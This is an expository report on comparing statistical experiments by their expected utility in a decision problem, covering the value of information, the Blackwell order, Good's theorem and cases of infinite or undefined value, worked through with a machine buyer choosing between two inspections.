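# Ranking Experiments by Their Expected Utility in a Decision Problem

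## Experiments, decision problems and rankings

Suppose the buyer of a second-hand machine can pay for only one of two inspections before deciding whether to take it. The first sometimes reveals the machine's condition for certain but otherwise reveals little, while the second always gives useful evidence but never certainty. Statisticians and economists study how to choose between such tests as the comparison of experiments. An *experiment* is any source of signals about a fact that the decision maker does not know, so a medical scan or a sample survey counts as well as a laboratory trial. One way to compare experiments is to fix the decision, calculate how well a person can expect to do with each experiment, and rank the experiments by those numbers. This method ranks the two inspections for this buyer, but a buyer who faces a different price may get the opposite ranking. Much of the theory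 is about how far rankings from different decisions can agree.

### The parts of a decision problem

The *state* of the world, usually written θ, is what the buyer does not know. Here there are two states, sound and faulty. The buyer starts with a *prior*, a probability p(θ) for each state before any signal arrives.

An experiment E is a table of probabilities with a row for each state and a column for each signal. The entry E(s | θ) is the probability of signal s when θ is the true state, so every row adds up to 1, but a column need not. Azrieli and Lehrer (2004), in *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure*, call the same object an information structure, and many economists call the whole table a "signal". The table describes only the test, not anyone's beliefs about the state, so an optimist and a pessimist who commission the same inspection face the same table. If all the rows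 are identical, each signal is equally likely in every state, and nobody can learn anything about the state from the experiment. If every signal can occur in only one state, the experiment reveals the state.

When signal s arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior* q, the probabilities of the states in the light of the signal:

q(θ) = p(θ) E(s | θ) / π(s), where π(s) is the sum of p(θ) E(s | θ) over all the states.

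The numerator is the probability that θ is true and s occurs. The denominator π(s) is the total probability that s occurs.

The buyer then picks an available *action* a, whose utility in state θ is u(a, θ). This utility is *state-dependent* because the same action can be worth different amounts in different states, and u can be any function of a and θ. Even the utility of doing nothing may vary with the state. For example, turning down a machine may be worse for the buyer if the machine is sound and a competitor puts it to work. The *expected utility* of an action at belief q is the average of u(a, θ) weighted by the probabilities q(θ), and the buyer takes the action with the highest expected utility.

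The states, the prior, the actions and the utilities together make up a *decision problem*. Definitions vary slightly. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses the term for only the actions and their utilities, which is convenient for studying what happens when the prior changes. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, let utility depend on the experiment and its outcome as well as on the action and the state, so it can include the inspector's fee or the cost of good items that a destructive test ruins. The definition above leaves out the fee to separate how much a test helps the decision from whether it is worth its price.

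Raiffa and Schlaifer also describe the problem as a game of four moves between the decision maker and chance. The decision maker chooses an experiment, and chance draws a signal with probabilities π(s). The decision maker sees the signal and chooses an action, and then chance draws the state with the posterior probabilities. The state is drawn last, even though the machine was sound or faulty all along, because the order of moves follows what the decision maker knows at each point. The joint probabilities of signal and state are the same as if the state were drawn first.

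People most often have experience that bears on the prior and on the rows of the table, such as how many machines of this age have faults and how often this test misses one. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that experience sometimes bears instead on the probabilities of the results and on the posteriors. For example, an inspection firm that has followed up its past customers may know directly how often each result occurred and how the machines then performed, so it does not need Bayes' rule to get the posteriors.

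### Two tests of one machine

Suppose the machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. It costs r, where 0 < r < 1, and is worth 1 to the buyer if sound and 0 if faulty. Buying therefore yields 1 − r if the machine is sound and −r if it is faulty, and not buying yields 0. Test A has three possible results and Test B has two. The first two rows below define the experiments, and the last two follow from them and the prior.

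| | A: fault found | A: unclear | A: certified | B: pass | B: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if sound | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability if faulty | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Overall probability | 1/6 | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Posterior probability of sound | 0 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The signal probabilities come from Azrieli and Lehrer, whose example has two equally likely, unnamed states. This report adds the machine and its buyer as an illustration.

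In Test A, the probability that the machine is sound and the result is "unclear" is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability that it is faulty and the result is "unclear" is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. An unclear result therefore has probability 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12, and the posterior probability of a sound machine is 1/4 divided by 7/12, which is 3/7, or about 0.43. This is slightly below the prior of 1/2 because faulty machines produce unclear results somewhat more often than sound ones. The other two results of Test A show for certain whether the machine is sound, since only a sound machine can get a certificate and only a faulty one can show a fault. In Test B, a pass has probability 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, and the posterior probability of a sound machine after a pass is 3/4.

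The average of the posteriors, weighted by their overall probabilities, must equal the prior. For Test A it is 1/6 × 0 + 7/12 × 3/7 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. Test A makes the buyer certain with probability 5/12 and otherwise barely moves the buyer's belief, from 1/2 to 3/7. Test B always moves the belief to 1/4 or 3/4, so it never makes the buyer certain.

The buyer's response to a result depends on the price r. If the buyer's belief is q, now just the probability that the machine is sound, the expected utility of buying is q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(−r) = q − r, so the buyer should buy when q is above r. At a price of 0.6, the buyer buys after a certificate or a pass and refuses after any other result. At 0.4, the buyer also buys after "unclear", since the belief is then 3/7, just above 0.4. At 0.2, the buyer buys after either result of Test B, so that test cannot change the decision, while Test A still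 prevents a bad purchase in the one case in six where it finds a fault.

### Complete and partial rankings

A ranking is *complete* if it compares every two things it ranks, with ties allowed. Finishing times in a race give a complete ranking of the runners. A ranking is *partial* if it leaves some pairs uncompared. Suppose one suitcase ranks above another when the second fits inside the first. A trunk then ranks above a cabin bag, but a ski bag and a deep square case have no order because neither fits inside the other. Ranking the luggage by volume would give a complete ranking that agrees with the fitting test wherever that test gives an order, but it would also place the square case above the ski bag for a reason that is irrelevant to a skier.

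Experiments can be ranked completely or partially. In a fixed decision problem, each experiment has a single value, the expected utility of the best choices it allows. Any two values can be compared, so this ranking is complete. A stricter ranking places E above F only if E is at least as useful as F in every decision problem, with any prior. Liang notes that this condition is strong and usually fails to order a given pair of experiments. The resulting partial ranking is the *Blackwell order*, which puts E above F exactly when F is a *garbling* of E, meaning E with added noise that does not depend on the state. The Blackwell order does not rank tests A and B against each other.

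Some experiments can be ranked without specifying the decision problem. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, considered a statistician who knows what share of a population has some characteristic H, say 10 per cent, and what share has another characteristic S, say 30 per cent. The share with both is either 3 per cent, as expected if the two were unrelated, or some other definite figure, and the statistician wants to find out which. The statistician may draw people at random from those with H, those without H, those with S or those without S, and check each person for the other characteristic. Whatever the statistician has to decide afterwards, drawing from the people with H, the rarest group, is best, and drawing from the people without H is worst. There is no general order between the people with S and the people without S, apart from special cases such as equal shares of H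 and S, so a statistician limited to those two groups would have to specify the decision problem to choose between them.

A buyer who must commission one of two tests gets no help from a ranking that does not order them. Raiffa and Schlaifer made this complaint about classical statistics, which compares strategies by how they perform in each state separately. Typically many strategies are each best in some state, but none is best in all of them. Yet "the decision maker must act and therefore he must choose". They proposed putting a utility on every consequence and a weight on every state, so that each strategy gets one number. One objection is that the result then depends heavily on the weights, and a different prior might reverse it. Raiffa and Schlaifer answered that choices without explicit weights are even more arbitrary, and mocked the "superstitious awe" with which statisticians treat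 the figures .05 and .95. Their answer seems right for one buyer making one decision. It is less persuasive when several people with different priors or different uses for the data have to agree on a single test.

### Origins

The comparison that holds for all decision problems is the older of the two ideas, at least in print. The mathematicians H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and S. Sherman devised it and told David Blackwell about it privately. Blackwell published it in 1951 and showed that for two states it coincides with the garbling comparison. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with extending the result to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removed that restriction. Raiffa and Schlaifer, at the Harvard Business School, turned to the single decision maker. One of their cases is an electronic component that may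 need adjustment by hand before installation. The only test is expensive and fallible, and although its result would tell the maker what to do, expected utility is 76 with the test and 82 from adjusting the component without it. The engineer Ronald Howard took up the question in 1966 in "Information Value Theory", a paper that Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprinted. Howard asked what a firm bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant, which sets an upper limit on what any real experiment about the same unknown can be worth. In his example, learning the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the firm's own cost, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide. This is because the firm can use the rival's bid to win the contract, while knowing its own cost mostly saves it from a few bad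 contracts. At about the same time, the economist Jacob Marschak was treating experiments as goods that people buy. Marschak (1968), in *Efficient Choice of Information Services*, placed the experiment at the start of a chain that runs through storage and communication to the final decision, and Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, studied how a rational user would choose among such chains, given their benefits, costs and delays.

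Howard and Marschak were both arguing against ranking experiments by Claude Shannon's entropy, which communication engineers already used to measure the amount of information. Entropy depends only on how probable the possible messages are, so it gives a complete ranking without considering anyone's payoffs. Marschak imagined a perfectly reliable forecaster who offers to reveal, for $1,000, either whether it will rain on a day a year from now or whether the stock that holds all his savings will be worthless by then. Each event has a 50 per cent chance, so each forecast carries exactly one bit, and the forecaster argues that they are worth the same. Marschak would not be indifferent, because losing his savings is much worse than getting wet. He thought Shannon's measure was valid for something else, roughly the cost of sending a message. He noted that a gallon of whiskey and a gallon of gasoline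 cost the same to transport, but differ in what they cost to make and how much people enjoy them.

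## Computing the value of an experiment

The buyer chooses a test before seeing its result, so the test's value must account for every possible result. For each signal s, the buyer computes the expected utility of the best action at the posterior q_s. The value of the test is the average of these utilities, weighted by each signal's overall probability π(s).

In symbols, the *value function* V gives, for any belief q, the highest expected utility that any action offers at that belief:

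V(q) = max_a Σ_θ q(θ) u(a, θ)

Here Σ_θ is a sum over the states, and max_a picks the action that makes the sum largest. The *value of the experiment* E is the expectation of V over the posteriors that E can produce:

W(E) = Σ_s π(s) V(q_s)

Subtracting V(p), the utility of acting on the prior alone, from W(E) gives the *value of information*. Since V(p) is the same for every experiment, W(E) and W(E) − V(p) rank experiments identically. If the signal can take a continuous range of values, an integral replaces the sum over signals. If there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best one, and V(q) is then the supremum of their expected utilities. De Lara (2026) points out in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that every experiment has a finite value if V is finite at every belief.

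### The two tests at a price of 0.4

The buyer who faces a price of 0.4 has the value function V(q) = max(q − 0.4, 0). The calculation for the two tests follows.

| Result | Probability | Posterior probability of sound | Best action | V at that posterior | Probability × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fault found | 1/6 | 0 | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| A: unclear | 7/12 | 3/7 | buy | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| A: certified | 1/4 | 1 | buy | 0.6 | 0.150 |
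| B: pass | 1/2 | 3/4 | buy | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| B: fail | 1/2 | 1/4 | refuse | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the last column gives W(A) = 0.167 and W(B) = 0.175, so Test B beats Test A by only about 0.008. With no test, the buyer acts on the prior, buys, and expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10. With a perfect test, the buyer would purchase the machine exactly when it is sound, which has probability 1/2 and yields 0.6, and so would expect 0.30.

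This buyer would buy without any test, so a test helps only by stopping a purchase. Test A does so when it finds a fault, which happens with probability 1/6 and saves 0.4, for a gain of 0.067. With Test B, the buyer avoids a faulty machine with probability 3/8, saving 0.4, and misses a sound one with probability 1/8, forgoing 0.6. The net gain is 0.150 − 0.075 = 0.075. Test A never turns the buyer away from a sound machine, but it detects only one faulty machine in three, while Test B detects three in four.

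Valuing each result separately gives the same gains. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define the value of a piece of news as the expected utility gained, at the new belief, by switching from the action that was best before to the one that is best now. For the buyer, this is the distance between the posterior and the price if the news moves the belief across the price, and zero otherwise. A found fault is worth 0.4 and a fail is worth 0.15, while the other three results are worth nothing because the buyer would have bought anyway. Moves of nearly the same size can have very different values. At a price of 0.5, news that moves the belief from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, but news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing. Frankel and Kamenica also show that every problem with two states and two actions, each best in one state, has this form for some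 price r once the utilities are rescaled.

They call the gain from learning the state for certain the *cost of uncertainty*. For this buyer it is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 at the prior. A single result can raise it. After an unclear result, the buyer buys a machine that is faulty with probability 4/7, so the cost of uncertainty is 4/7 × 0.4 = 0.229. But a test cannot raise it on average, and the expected fall equals the value of information. Test A lowers the cost from 0.20 to an average of 0.133, and Test B lowers it to an average of 0.125.

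### Choosing the whole plan in advance

The buyer could also settle everything beforehand by writing down an action for each possible result. Holmstrom (2003), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gives both methods and notes that they lead to the same choices. If α(s) is the action planned for signal s, the value of the experiment is the expected utility of the best plan:

W(E) = max_α Σ_s Σ_θ p(θ) E(s | θ) u(α(s), θ)

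Test B has two results and the buyer has two actions, so there are four plans. Always buying yields 0.10, never buying yields 0, and buying only after a fail yields −0.075. The best plan is to buy only after a pass, which yields 0.175, the same value as before. Test A has three results, so there are eight plans, and the best is to buy unless the test finds a fault.

The methods agree because the sum splits into one part for each signal, and each part depends only on the action planned for that signal. The buyer can choose the action after a pass independently of the action after a fail, so the best plan consists of the best action for each signal. By Bayes' rule, p(θ)E(s | θ) equals π(s)q_s(θ), so the part for signal s is π(s) times the expected utility of the planned action at the posterior. The factor π(s) is the same for all actions, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

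This also gives a shortcut, since the buyer can skip the posteriors altogether:

W(E) = Σ_s max_a Σ_θ p(θ) E(s | θ) u(a, θ)

If Test A gives an unclear result, buying contributes 1/4 × 0.6 − 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.017. Here 1/4 is the probability that the machine is sound and the result is unclear, and 1/3 is the probability that it is faulty and the result is unclear. Refusing contributes 0, so the buyer buys.

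The posterior also helps show when two experiments have the same value, which is hard to see from the shortcut. Tamuz (2026) observes in *The Value and Cost of Information* that the posterior itself can be treated as the signal, since the best action depends on the signal only through the posterior. If the inspector prints passes on blue or white paper at random, both colours lead to the same posterior, so the buyer can count them as one result. Two experiments that produce the same posteriors with the same probabilities therefore have the same value in every decision problem with that prior.

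### Why free information never lowers expected utility

In all these cases the buyer does at least as well with a test as without one, because of the shape of V. Plotted against the belief q, the expected utility of refusing is a flat line at 0, and the expected utility of buying is a line that rises from −0.4 to 0.6. V is the higher of the two lines at each q, so it is flat up to q = 0.4 and rises after that. In any decision problem, the expected utility of each action is linear in the probabilities, and V is the maximum of these linear functions.

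A maximum of linear functions is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. When a belief is a weighted average of two others, each action's expected utility at that belief is the same weighted average of its expected utilities at the other two. That average cannot exceed the weighted average of the highest expected utilities at those two beliefs. This is true of every action, including the best one.

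The two posteriors of Test B are 1/4, where V is 0, and 3/4, where V is 0.35. The straight line between these points on the graph of V has height 0.175 at the prior of 1/2, and this is W(B). V itself is 0.10 at the prior, so the value of information is the difference, 0.075. The same argument works with more than two signals. The posteriors average to the prior and V is convex, so by Jensen's inequality W(E), the average of V over the posteriors, is at least V(p) for every experiment E.

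The planning method gives an even shorter proof. One plan is to ignore the signal and always take the action that was best at the prior. That plan yields V(p), so the best plan yields at least as much. The two plans yield the same amount exactly when a single action is best after every signal that can occur, as with Test B at a price of 0.2. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income. A government that can choose a separate tax regime for each part of the country will do at least as well as with any uniform regime, because it can pick the best regime for each part.

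Philosophers know this result as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the question and its answer further back. In 1931 Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave the example of a card lying face down. The probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13 if one knows only that it came from a full pack, but 1/5 if one also notices a mark on its back and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Hosiasson argued that a person choosing among bets can expect to gain at least as much by using the probability that takes more into account. Frank Ramsey had sketched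 a proof in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954. Good also applied the theorem to evidence a person already has, by treating a look at one's own records as another free observation.

The theorem is about the chooser's expected utility before the signal arrives, so it does not guarantee a better outcome. With probability 1/8, Test B fails a sound machine that the buyer would have bought without the test, which leaves the buyer worse off.

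It also assumes that there is one chooser, with one prior and one set of utilities, and that nobody else responds to what the chooser learns. If the seller raised the price on hearing of a good report, the buyer could lose by commissioning one. The information must be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that getting it takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes explicit that the chooser must also be sure of updating by Bayes' rule and then taking the best action. A compulsive loser who reads the evidence correctly and then picks the worst action has no reason to want the evidence.

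Learning must also not change the state, the actions or the payoffs. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He is certain that it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography and could find out who the villain is before choosing. Finding out would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without knowing. If reading a spoiled novel counts as a different action from reading a fresh one, the assumption still fails, because the information has changed which actions are available. Someone with several priors instead of one can also have reason to turn down free evidence, a puzzle that *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) examines.

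### Estimates and forecasts

A buyer with two actions can ignore small changes in belief, but when the action can vary continuously, every change may matter. Frankel and Kamenica give two problems with continuous actions in which the value of an experiment has a simple formula.

In *quadratic-loss estimation*, the state is a number, the action is an estimate a of that number, and the utility is −(a − θ)², so large errors cost disproportionately more than small ones. The best estimate is the mean of the posterior. The expected squared error is then the variance of the posterior, so V(q) = −var_q(θ), and the value of information is the expected fall in variance:

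W(E) − V(p) = var_p(θ) − Σ_s π(s) var_{q_s}(θ)

This number also equals the expected squared distance between the posterior mean and the prior mean, so the value of a signal is the square of the distance it moves the estimate.

Suppose a valuer has to estimate the value of the machine, which is worth 1 if sound and 0 if faulty. The prior variance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. In Test A, a certificate or a found fault leaves no variance, and an unclear result leaves 3/7 × 4/7 = 0.245. The expected remaining variance is 7/12 × 0.245 = 0.143, so the test is worth 0.25 − 0.143 = 0.107. In Test B, either result leaves 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875, so the test is worth 0.0625. The valuer should choose Test A, although the buyer at a price of 0.4 should choose Test B.

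In the other problem, the action is a forecast that gives a probability to every state, and the utility is minus the *Brier score*. The score is the sum over states of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the truth, which is 1 for the state that occurs and 0 for the rest. The best forecast is the forecaster's belief. At belief q the expected score is Σ_θ q(θ)(1 − q(θ)), and the value of information is the expected fall in this sum. The value of a single signal is the sum over states of the squared differences between the posterior and prior probabilities.

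With two states coded 0 and 1, every experiment has twice the value under the Brier score that it has under quadratic loss. With three states, the two losses can rank experiments differently. Suppose a machine is worth 0, 1 or 10, each with probability 1/3. One test reveals only whether it is worth 10, and another reveals only whether it is worth 0. Each test picks out one of three equally likely states, so both have value 1/3 under the Brier score. Under quadratic loss, a test's value is the expected reduction in the variance of the machine's worth, which starts at about 20.2. The test for 10 reduces the variance to about 0.2 on average, because a no leaves only 0 and 1, which are close together. The test for 0 reduces it to 13.5 on average, because a no leaves 1 and 10. The tests therefore have values of about 20.1 and 6.7, because quadratic loss depends on how far apart the states are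 as well as on their probabilities.

### What state-dependent utility changes

Often each action pays some amount of money in each state, and a single utility function converts these amounts into u(a, θ). State-dependent utility is more general because the same payment can be worth more in one state than in another. The calculation of W is the same in both cases because it uses only the values of u(a, θ). But the value of a test depends on whether a state's effect on utility varies with the action.

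Suppose the buyer facing a price of 0.4 has made a side bet that loses 0.3 if the machine is sound and nothing if it is faulty, whether or not the purchase goes ahead. Now suppose instead that there is no side bet, but a competitor will buy any machine the buyer turns down, which costs the buyer 0.3 if that machine is sound.

| | Original problem | Side bet | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.100 | −0.050 | 0.100 |
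| Test A | 0.167 | 0.017 | 0.167 |
| Test B | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.138 |
| Perfect information | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.300 |

The side bet lowers every figure by 0.15, its expected loss, so the differences between the figures stay the same. The competitor increases the loss from turning down a sound machine. Test B sometimes leads to this and Test A never does, so Test A is now better.

The side bet is an example of a general rule. Adding a term γ(θ) that depends only on the state to the utility of every action changes V(q) by the expectation of γ under q. Because that expectation is linear in q and the posteriors average to the prior, W(E) and V(p) change by the same amount, so the value of information stays the same. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, also proves a converse. If two value functions differ only by such a linear term, then, setting aside actions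 that are never uniquely best, the problems have the same actions up to relabeling, and their utilities differ only by a function of the state.

The side bet can be seen as a second decision problem, alongside the first, with only one action. If the second problem offers a real choice, information can be worth more. Suppose the buyer must also make the valuer's estimate, and the two utilities add. The values of information then add too, so Test A is worth 0.067 + 0.107 = 0.174 and Test B is worth 0.075 + 0.0625 = 0.138. De Lara proves that every experiment is at least as valuable in a new problem as in the old one only if the new problem is equivalent to the old one with a separate problem alongside it. Adding options to the original problem can make experiments less valuable. If the buyer could take a sure 0.6 in place of the machine, no test would be worth anything.

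### Trading the prior against the utilities

In the shortcut formula, the prior and the utility appear only as the product p(θ)u(a, θ). Replacing the prior p with another prior p′ and multiplying every utility in state θ by p(θ)/p′(θ) therefore leaves W(E) unchanged for every experiment, as long as both priors give positive probability to the same states.

The original buyer gives the machine an even chance of being sound and gets 0.6 from buying a sound machine and −0.4 from buying a faulty one. An optimist thinks the machine is sound with probability 0.8. For the optimist's products of probability and utility to match the original buyer's, the optimist's utility must be 0.6 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 from buying a sound machine and −0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = −1 from buying a faulty one. Refusing still gives 0. Without a test, the optimist expects 0.8 × 0.375 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.10 from buying, the same as the original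 buyer.

The optimist expects the machine to pass Test B with probability 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the other buyer. After a pass, the optimist believes the machine is sound with probability 0.923, compared with 0.75 for the other buyer, so the expected utility of buying is 0.923 × 0.375 − 0.077 × 1 = 0.269. After a fail, the optimist refuses. The value of the test is therefore 0.65 × 0.269 = 0.175, the same as for the other buyer. Test A has value 0.167 and perfect information has value 0.30 for both buyers.

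They also make the same choice after every result. Each buys when the result is more than 2/3 as likely from a sound machine as from a faulty one. This threshold is (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.6) for the original buyer and (0.2 × 1)/(0.8 × 0.375) for the optimist. Whitmeyer uses such ratios to describe a decision problem without mentioning a prior.

So nobody can work out the prior from which tests a person prefers, or from what the person does with the results. The problem extends to bets and other ordinary choices. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that with two states, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits a person's preferences if one rescales the utilities to match. The usual solution is to assume that money has the same utility in every state. A person's choices can show that some prior and utility function fit that assumption, but not that the person actually has them.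 That would take other evidence, such as the two buyers' answers when asked how often they expect Test B to give a pass.

The interchange is also useful in proofs. Any problem with n states, all of positive probability, is equivalent to one in which every state has probability 1/n and the utilities are n p(θ)u(a, θ). So if one experiment is at least as valuable as another for every utility function when the states are equally likely, it is at least as valuable for every utility function under any prior. This works only if utility may depend on the state in any way. If a given sum of money must have the same utility in every state, the rescaling usually breaks that requirement, and a change of prior can then alter the ranking in ways that no permitted change of utility can undo.

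## When one decision problem ranks every pair

At a price of 0.4, Test A has the value 0.167 and Test B has the value 0.175. The ranking by W is *complete* because W assigns each experiment a real number, so for any two experiments, either one ranks higher or they tie. Their signals can be very different. The buyer can compare Test B with a test drive or a phone call to the previous owner, as long as the buyer can write down a table of probabilities for each. The ranking is also *transitive*: if W(E) is at least W(F) and W(F) is at least W(G), then W(E) is at least W(G).

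The argument needs only one real number for each experiment, which requires one prior, one utility function and an average that exists and is finite. A buyer who cannot settle between a prior of 0.5 and one of 0.3 has two numbers for each test. Test B is ahead at 0.5, but Test A is ahead at 0.3, with a value of 0.090 against 0.065. Two partners with different utility functions can also disagree on the ranking, and a later section covers both cases. Even a buyer with one prior and one utility function can have difficulty ranking experiments if W is not a finite number.

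### When no action is best

Suppose a rival has bid 0.4 for the machine, and the buyer can have it for any higher bid. At a belief q above 0.4 the buyer wants to win, but no winning bid is best, because a slightly lower bid above 0.4 also wins and costs less. The maximum in the definition of V therefore does not exist. The supremum, which is the smallest number that no bid's expected utility exceeds, does exist and equals q − 0.4. With the supremum, V is the same function as when the seller asked for 0.4, so the tests keep their values of 0.167 and 0.175.

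The buyer cannot reach these values but can come as close as they like. Because W(B) exceeds W(A), some plan with Test B still yields more than every plan with Test A. One such plan is to bid 0.401 after a pass, which yields 0.1745.

*Complementary Information Sources* (Wang 2026) gives conditions under which a best plan always exists: there are finitely many states, the utility is continuous in the action, and the set of actions is *compact*. A compact set of numbers is bounded and contains its endpoints. The set of winning bids is not compact because it excludes 0.4. If the seller favored the buyer when bids were equal, 0.4 would be the best bid. Wang's conditions also make the utilities bounded, so W is finite.

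### When the value is infinite

With finitely many states, W can be finite even if utility is unbounded. If the highest utility that any action gives in each state is finite, V(q) is at most the average of these utilities weighted by q. It is at least the expected utility of any one action, such as refusing. W(E) lies between the same limits for every experiment.

A valuer who may give any number as an estimate can have arbitrarily low utility, but every experiment has a finite value because the highest utility in each state is 0. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, gives another finite value function, the negative of Shannon's entropy. It is the value function of a forecaster whose utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the true state. That utility falls without limit as the probability goes to zero, but with two states V never falls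 below −0.69.

If utility is unbounded above, two experiments can both have infinite value even when one is more informative. Suppose the seller has an unlimited stock of machines from one batch, all sound or all faulty, at 0.6 each. Without a test the buyer orders none. After a pass on Test B, the buyer's belief that the batch is sound is 0.75, and an order of n machines yields an expected 0.15n, which grows without limit. V(0.75) is therefore infinite, and so is W(B). A perfect test also has infinite value, so the two tie, even though a plan to order n machines after a good result yields an expected 0.2n with the perfect test and 0.075n with Test B.

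If infinity counts as a value, the ranking is still complete, but a tie at infinity doesn't help the buyer choose. At a price of 0.4, the buyer would order without limit even without a test, so the value of information is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. De Lara considers only problems with finite value functions for this reason.

A limit on the stock would solve the problem. With N machines for sale, the perfect test has value 0.2N, Test A 0.1N and Test B 0.075N. This order is the same for every N, so it seems reasonable to keep it when the stock is unlimited. Decision theorists have a similar difficulty with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Its expectation is infinite, and so is the expectation of a half chance of playing it. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes a remedy using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite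 numbers of different sizes. The half chance then has exactly half the expectation of the full gamble, but preferences no longer satisfy the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

In some problems the value is finite for most experiments and infinite for a few. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, describe a chooser who picks a scale a, zero or more, and receives 2a − θa², where θ is 0 or 1. If q is the probability that θ is 1, the best scale is 1/q and the expected payoff V(q) is also 1/q. This is finite unless the chooser is certain that θ is 0, in which case they would increase a without limit. Suppose θ is 1 for sound machines. Test B never gives certainty, and its value is 1/2 × 4/3 + 1/2 × 4 = 2.67. Test A can prove that θ is 0, so its value is infinite and the problem ranks it equal to a perfect test.

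### When the value is undefined

With finitely many states, W can be infinite but not undefined, because any single action gives V a finite lower bound. With infinitely many states, V can lack a lower bound. Suppose the buyer facing a price of 0.4 also holds a bet on a fair coin, tossed until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the buyer wins or loses 2ⁿ with equal chance. For each n, the possible gain adds 2⁻ⁿ × 1/2 × 2ⁿ = 1/2 to the expectation and the possible loss subtracts 1/2. The gains and the losses each sum to infinity, so the expectation is undefined. The buyer holds the bet whatever happens to the machine, so W(E) is undefined for every test, including a perfect one.

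A side bet with a finite expectation doesn't change the ranking. This bet is just as unrelated to the machine, so it seems wrong that it should stop the buyer from choosing a test. The buyer can avoid this problem by averaging the difference between the payoffs from two tests. The bet then cancels out in every state, and Test B is again ahead by about 0.008.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a different rule, *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if its chance of reaching each payoff level is at least as high, and its chance of reaching some level is higher. If two options carry the same chances of infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes, their expectations are undefined, but the chooser can check for dominance among the remaining outcomes.

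In the machine example, a perfect test gives a gain of 0.6 with probability 1/2 and never a loss. Test B gives that gain with probability 3/8 and a loss of 0.4 with probability 1/8. The perfect test dominates Test B, even after the coin bet is added to both. But Test A gives the gain with probability 1/2 and the loss with probability 1/3, so neither A nor B dominates the other, and the rule gives only a partial ranking.

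### Ties

A complete ranking compares every pair of experiments, and many pairs tie. At a price of 0.5, for example, both tests have a value of 0.125. With Test A, the buyer purchases only certified machines, a quarter of the time, and none of them are faulty. With Test B, the buyer purchases half the time, and a quarter of those machines are faulty.

Even a tiny difference in fees settles the choice between two tests that tie. But when a partial ranking doesn't compare two tests, a small improvement to one of them usually doesn't change that. For example, the Blackwell order would still not rank Test A against Test B if Test A caught slightly more faults.

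Some ties arise because an experiment never changes the action. At a price of 0.2, Test B never changes what the buyer does, so it ties with tossing a coin, although it ranks above the coin in the Blackwell order. Test A still adds 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.033, because it sometimes finds a fault. Test B adds nothing at prices of 0.25 or below and 0.75 or above, whereas Test A adds something at every price between 0 and 1, because it can make the buyer certain that there is a fault or certain that there is none.

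An observer can learn about the chooser from such ties. If the buyer is indifferent between Test B and no test, the price must be outside the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Whitmeyer proves that, for any problem with finitely many useful actions, a finite list of ties and strict preferences between experiments is enough to identify the beliefs at which each action is best.

De Lara and Gossner (2019) show in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that an experiment is worthless if and only if its posteriors fall in the *confidence set* with probability 1. This set contains the beliefs at which every action that is optimal at the prior remains optimal.

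For the buyer at a price of 0.4, the confidence set is every belief from 0.4 to 1, and the value of a test is the average distance between the posterior and this set. De Lara and Gossner show that in other decision problems, the value is at most a constant times this average distance. At a price of 0.5, the buyer is indifferent before any test, and both actions remain optimal only at a belief of 0.5. The confidence set is then a single point, so any test that can change the belief has positive value.

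### Why weak tests are often worth nothing

A sound machine passes a test of strength t with probability 1/2 + t, and a faulty one passes with probability 1/2 − t. The strength ranges from 0, where the result is pure noise, to 1/2, where the test is perfect. Test B has t = 1/4. With an even prior, the probability that the machine is sound becomes 1/2 + t after a pass and 1/2 − t after a fail. The table gives the value of information for two buyers and for the valuer who minimises squared error.

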